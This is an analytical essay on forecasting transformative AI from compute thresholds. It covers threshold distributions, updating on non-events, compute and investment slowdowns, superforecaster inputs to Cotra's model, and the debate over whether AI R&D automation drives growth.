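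Exponential growth turns a huge uncertainty about compute into a moderate one about dates. The top of the range is a hundred trillion times the bottom, but compute growing at the faster rate covers it in 13.6 years. The 80 percent interval for when compute crosses the threshold is 1.4 to 12.2 years at the faster rate and 2.5 to 22.6 years at the slower one.

A forecaster who considers the two growth rates equally likely should average the probabilities, not the dates. The resulting median is 8.8 years, somewhat earlier than the midpoint of the two medians, because the fast scenario contributes more of the probability in the early years.

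### Updating when nothing happens

Now suppose that compute has risen by four orders of magnitude and the event has not occurred. We can rule out thresholds below $10^{31}$ FLOP, and the remaining probability spreads evenly over ten orders of magnitude instead of fourteen. In general, the chance of a crossing in the next year is

$$\frac{F(C(t+1)) - F(C(t))}{1 - F(C(t))}$$

At the faster rate, the chance of the event in the coming year is 1.03 divided by 10, or about 10 percent, up from 7.4 percent at the start. But the median threshold is now five orders of magnitude away, which will take 4.9 years to cover, so the median date has moved from 6.8 to 8.7 years after the start. A forecaster can therefore consistently say that the event has become more likely in the coming year and that it will probably happen later than she first thought.

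This update assumes that a run above the threshold would have revealed the capability. If such a run reveals it only half the time, because developers use the wrong data or never try the relevant task, the chance that compute has already passed the threshold is still one in six. The compute needed for learned weather models, for example, was affordable years before anyone seriously tried to build them.

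### How the shape of the distribution matters

Nothing in the evidence favours a log-uniform distribution in particular. The table compares it with three alternatives, all at 10.7-fold growth.

| Distribution of the threshold | Chance in the first year | Median | Chance in the next year after four orders of magnitude without the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 7.4% | 6.8 years | 10% |
| Bell-shaped on the log scale, centred on $10^{34}$ with a standard deviation of 3.5 orders, cut off below $10^{27}$ | 2.2% | 6.9 years | 11% |
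| Half the probability in the first four orders, half in the other ten | 13% | 3.9 years | 10% |
| Log-uniform, but with a 10% chance that no amount of compute is enough | 6.6% | 7.6 years | 9% |

The bell-shaped distribution has almost the same median as the log-uniform one but puts less than a third as much probability on the first year. Two forecasters can therefore agree on a median date but disagree sharply about how urgent it is to prepare.

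In the third row, the yearly chance climbs to about 20 percent as compute approaches $10^{31}$ FLOP, then halves once compute passes that level. Someone would expect this pattern if they thought current methods will either succeed soon or turn out to lack something important.

Cotra gave a 10 percent weight to the possibility that all her anchors were too low, and the last row shows how such a weight grows. After four orders of magnitude without the event, the chance that no amount of compute is enough rises from 10 to 13 percent, and after twelve it reaches 44 percent.

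### When compute growth slows

A slowdown changes the forecast more than any of these shapes does. Suppose growth stays at 1.03 orders of magnitude a year for four years, then falls to 0.3, so that effective compute only doubles each year. With the log-uniform distribution, the median moves from 6.8 years to about 13.6.

Fast growth followed by a slowdown concentrates probability in the near term and leaves a long tail. The chance of crossing the threshold during the four fast years is 29 percent, and the slow period takes almost 14 years to add another 29 percentage points. If the fast years pass without a crossing, the median date is another 16 years away, and the chance of a crossing in the following year is only about 3 percent, compared with about 10 percent if fast growth had continued.

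Published forecasts have this shape. With its default inputs, Epoch AI's Direct Approach model gives a median of 2036 but only a 70 percent probability by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the group's forecasters reports that its model gives a 70 percent probability by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, assuming developers go as fast as is technically feasible. He considers these figures overconfident and lowers them to 60 and 80 percent. An author at the AI Futures Project had earlier explained to a reader that evidence against short timelines can widen the uncertainty, because it shifts probability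 to later years, when compute and the research workforce grow more slowly.

Three analyses from 2025 and 2026 examine the slowdown in compute scaling. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, attributes it to the growing delay between planning a model and deploying it. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but a data centre costing a few billion dollars takes one to two years to build, and a $300 billion investment would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about a year before investors can see whether the last increase paid off. The essay estimates that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035, but allows that the delay per tenfold increase might be only four months.

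Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate what slower growth would do to METR's time horizons. Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithmic efficiency improves as laboratories spend compute on experiments. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, the growth rate of the horizon is

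$$g_h = \varepsilon\,(1 + r)\,g_C$$

Here $g_C$ is the growth rate of total research compute, $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent, and $r$ is the percentage by which algorithms improve when experimental compute rises by 1 percent. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, because it slows both the growth of training compute and algorithmic progress.

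They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown.

The evidence for a constant $\varepsilon$ comes from only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and Whitfill and colleagues found some sign that it falls as compute grows. When they allowed for this, the projected delay even for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. But capabilities could also arrive sooner than they projected, because the trend in time horizons has sped up since the period they fitted, and their model doesn't allow for AI researchers replacing experimental compute.

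Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) assumes that compute growth will slow, from 2.6-fold a year until 2029 to 2-fold in 2030 and then gradually to 1.25-fold in 2058. Even so, its median date for automating 99 percent of AI research is 2032. In the model, AI takes over research tasks while compute is still growing quickly, and the resulting algorithmic progress makes up for much of the later slowdown. Kwa calls his parameters "basically educated guesses".

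How much a slowdown matters therefore depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. With flat budgets and hardware that becomes 1.5 times as cost-effective each year, physical compute grows by 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, total growth is about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, as in the example. If they keep improving threefold each year, total growth is 0.65, and the median comes after 8.4 years instead of 13.6.

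### Current limits on money, power and chips

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chip production would permit a training run of about $9 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in 2030, with a range from $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$. Fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would reach about $1.6 \times 10^{30}$, which is above that estimate but within its range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes current growth as technically feasible until about 2030, and reports that experts disagree about energy and data after that.

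The supply of computing hardware was still growing fast in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowdown since. Individual developers are growing faster than the total. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers can outpace the world's supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it, and that share cannot grow indefinitely.

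Money looks likely to run short before the technical limits are reached. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth would depend on savings or outside finance. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report, collects several forecasts. JPMorgan expects AI capital spending to almost double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, then level off by early 2028. Morgan Stanley expects growth in cloud companies' spending to slow to 12 percent in 2028, and Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10 percent that year.

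These forecasts predict a slowdown close to the one in the example, but starting sooner. For 2027, Goldman Sachs expects the largest companies' spending to grow by 50 percent, while the research firm Entext expects about 25 percent.

In November 2026 the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at AI companies, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres. 钛媒体's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元，降幅高达28%* gives the earlier figure as $1.53 trillion and reports that SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of chip shipments by only 17 percent.

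Even if a 40 percent cut reduced compute by the full 40 percent, the loss would be 0.22 orders of magnitude. That would delay a crossing by less than three months if compute grows by 1.03 orders a year, or by about nine months if it grows by 0.3. A lower growth rate can delay a crossing for longer than a lower level of spending, because the shortfall it causes widens every year.

Demand does not seem to be the constraint. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that companies renting out AI chips have customers lined up for years, even as analysts trim their spending forecasts. But a queue for chips at today's prices is weak evidence that customers would pay for a hundred times as many.

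### How the 2022 tournament changed Cotra's result

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 169 people, including 80 "superforecasters" with strong records on other questions, to predict quantities such as the cost of the largest AI training run. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, changing $C(t)$ but keeping Cotra's distribution $F$ over the compute requirement.

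| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| FLOP per dollar | $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ in 2025 | $7 \times 10^{17}$ in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

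The median date for having enough compute moved from about 2050 to about 2090, and the probability of having enough by 2050 fell from 46 to 20 percent. With the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs, the median was about 2065, and with their most conservative ones it was after 2100.

The doubling time of spending made the largest difference. Together, spending and prices make physical compute grow by 0.24 orders of magnitude a year on Cotra's inputs and 0.11 on the superforecasters'. The superforecasters were more optimistic about algorithms, but this could not make up for slow growth in spending, because their question concerned only image recognition and Cotra's model caps the total gain from better algorithms.

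Multiplying the first two rows gives the size of the largest run, $3.8 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP for Cotra and $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ for the superforecasters. Grok 4, in 2025, used about an eighth of Cotra's figure and 20 times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters missed by more, although they made their predictions later and for an earlier date. Their reasoning explains part of the error. One team wrote that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million, and according to another summary, five of a team's eight forecasters had used faulty data on chip prices, as Hadshar records.

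With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gave about a 35 percent chance of enough compute for transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked them directly about transformative AI, which required a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15 percent, their median was 3.75 percent. Some of the gap must come from doubt about Cotra's compute requirement and some from doubt that sufficient compute would produce such growth, but the survey does not show how much each contributes.

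The AI Futures Project has tried to make its forecast date less sensitive to the threshold by choosing a different measure. Its simplest model tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. One author's median estimates put uplift at 2 now and 20 for the automated coder, with uplift minus one doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 on that scale takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the target uplift to 32, the value in the group's full model, adds less than four months.

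The uncertainty now lies in the present value, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. Starting from 1.04 would more than double the wait, to 44 months. This measure still gives a far narrower range than Cotra's anchors do, but for a milestone in software engineering rather than the transformation of the economy.

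### Many thresholds at once

So far the calculation has treated transformation as one event with one threshold. Suppose instead that a hundred sciences each have their own threshold, drawn independently from the same log-uniform range, and that each science changes abruptly when it crosses its threshold, as structural biology did in 2020. At the faster growth rate, about seven sciences (usually between five and ten) cross their thresholds each year, for a total of about 29 after four years. Science as a whole therefore appears to change steadily, even though each field changes abruptly. Michaud and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain smooth loss curves.

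The date then depends on how many sciences must cross their thresholds to count as transformation. If any one of the hundred is enough, compute reaches the lowest threshold in less than two months on average. Reaching the thresholds for half of them takes 6.8 years, give or take about eight months, and reaching all of them takes about 13.5 years. The estimate for half the sciences is so precise because independent errors average out, even though each individual threshold remains as uncertain as before.

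Independence between the thresholds is a strong assumption. They could all lie within two orders of magnitude of one another, at an unknown point in the range. Nothing would happen for years, and then every science would change within two years. This could happen if each science depends on the same general ability, such as carrying out a long project without supervision.

Forecasters can also learn more from many thresholds than from one. When a single threshold has not yet been crossed, we know only that it lies above the compute used so far. If 29 of a hundred sciences have crossed their thresholds after compute has grown by four orders of magnitude, the assumed range looks about right, but if only three have, most of the thresholds must lie higher than the forecaster assumed.

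METR's model applies this idea to the tasks within AI research. The share $f$ of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute $E$:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E_{50}/E)^{v}}$$

$E_{50}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ measures how tightly the thresholds cluster. With Kwa's range for $v$, going from half the tasks to 99 percent takes between 3 and 8.4 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Even a few tasks left for people can therefore limit a project for years. Even if AI does its share instantly, the project speeds up only tenfold when AI does 90 percent of the tasks and a hundredfold when it does 99 percent.

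### One general threshold or the sum of many

Many forecasts nevertheless focus on one threshold, the automation of AI research. If crossing it greatly speeds up algorithmic progress, other thresholds would be crossed soon after. In the example, tripling the growth rate would cut the time needed for compute to grow by ten remaining orders of magnitude from nearly ten years to a little over three. The date of transformation would then depend mainly on when AI can do AI research, even if every science has its own threshold.

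Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject this picture in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They expect AI to take over a growing range of ordinary work in successive waves, and most of the economic gain to come from automating that work. Their historical argument is that American labour productivity has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1988, with research and development accounting for about 0.4 points, or a fifth, and more and better equipment for about half. American employers also pay about 20 times as much for labour in general as for research labour, so automating all work is worth far more than automating research.

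Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is hard to automate completely. An occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The others require equipment, long projects or coordination with colleagues. By the time AI can do all of this, it should already be able to do most other jobs. Full automation of research lies near the top of the range of the hundred thresholds because it needs nearly every ability. Some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they count planning studies of disease as needing more than abstract reasoning, although much of that work takes place at a desk.

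A reply, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, accepts much of the economics but places AI research lower in the range than other research because it needs no wet laboratory, is barely regulated, and is the job AI companies understand best. Researchers' high salaries also justify expensive AI labour, and a few brilliant ideas can make up for many failures, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable. The reply also argues that governments will care more about chips, weapons and cyber operations than about general growth, so a country might automate strategic research first even if broad automation would make it richer.

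Past growth figures cannot settle this, because they record what research achieved with a limited supply of human researchers. Much depends on whether AI research can accelerate without more chips, which Erdil and Barnett consider unlikely. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If research labour and compute contribute equally at the start and $\sigma$ is below 1, unlimited AI labour with a fixed stock of chips can raise research output by at most a factor of

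$$2^{\,\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Erdil and Barnett cite an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which gives a limit of about 5. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for AI research corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.87, which gives a limit of about 100. At an elasticity of 1 or above, there is no limit. A modest difference in the elasticity, which nobody has measured well, therefore separates a brief acceleration from one that could carry AI past many thresholds. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes there is a good chance that compute will not hold the process back, but labels its analysis a rough research note.

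The order in which fields have changed since 2025 gives some support to each side. AI began solving famous open problems in mathematics before it had replaced most office workers, which counts against the view that ordinary jobs will be automated first. But proofs need only reasoning, so on Erdil and Barnett's account mathematics should be among the first kinds of research to change. AI research falls between mathematics and medicine, because a program can test code in seconds, but finding out whether a new training method works at scale takes a large share of a company's chips for weeks. If coding takes up a third of researchers' time, even the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported speeds up the research as a whole by only a third.
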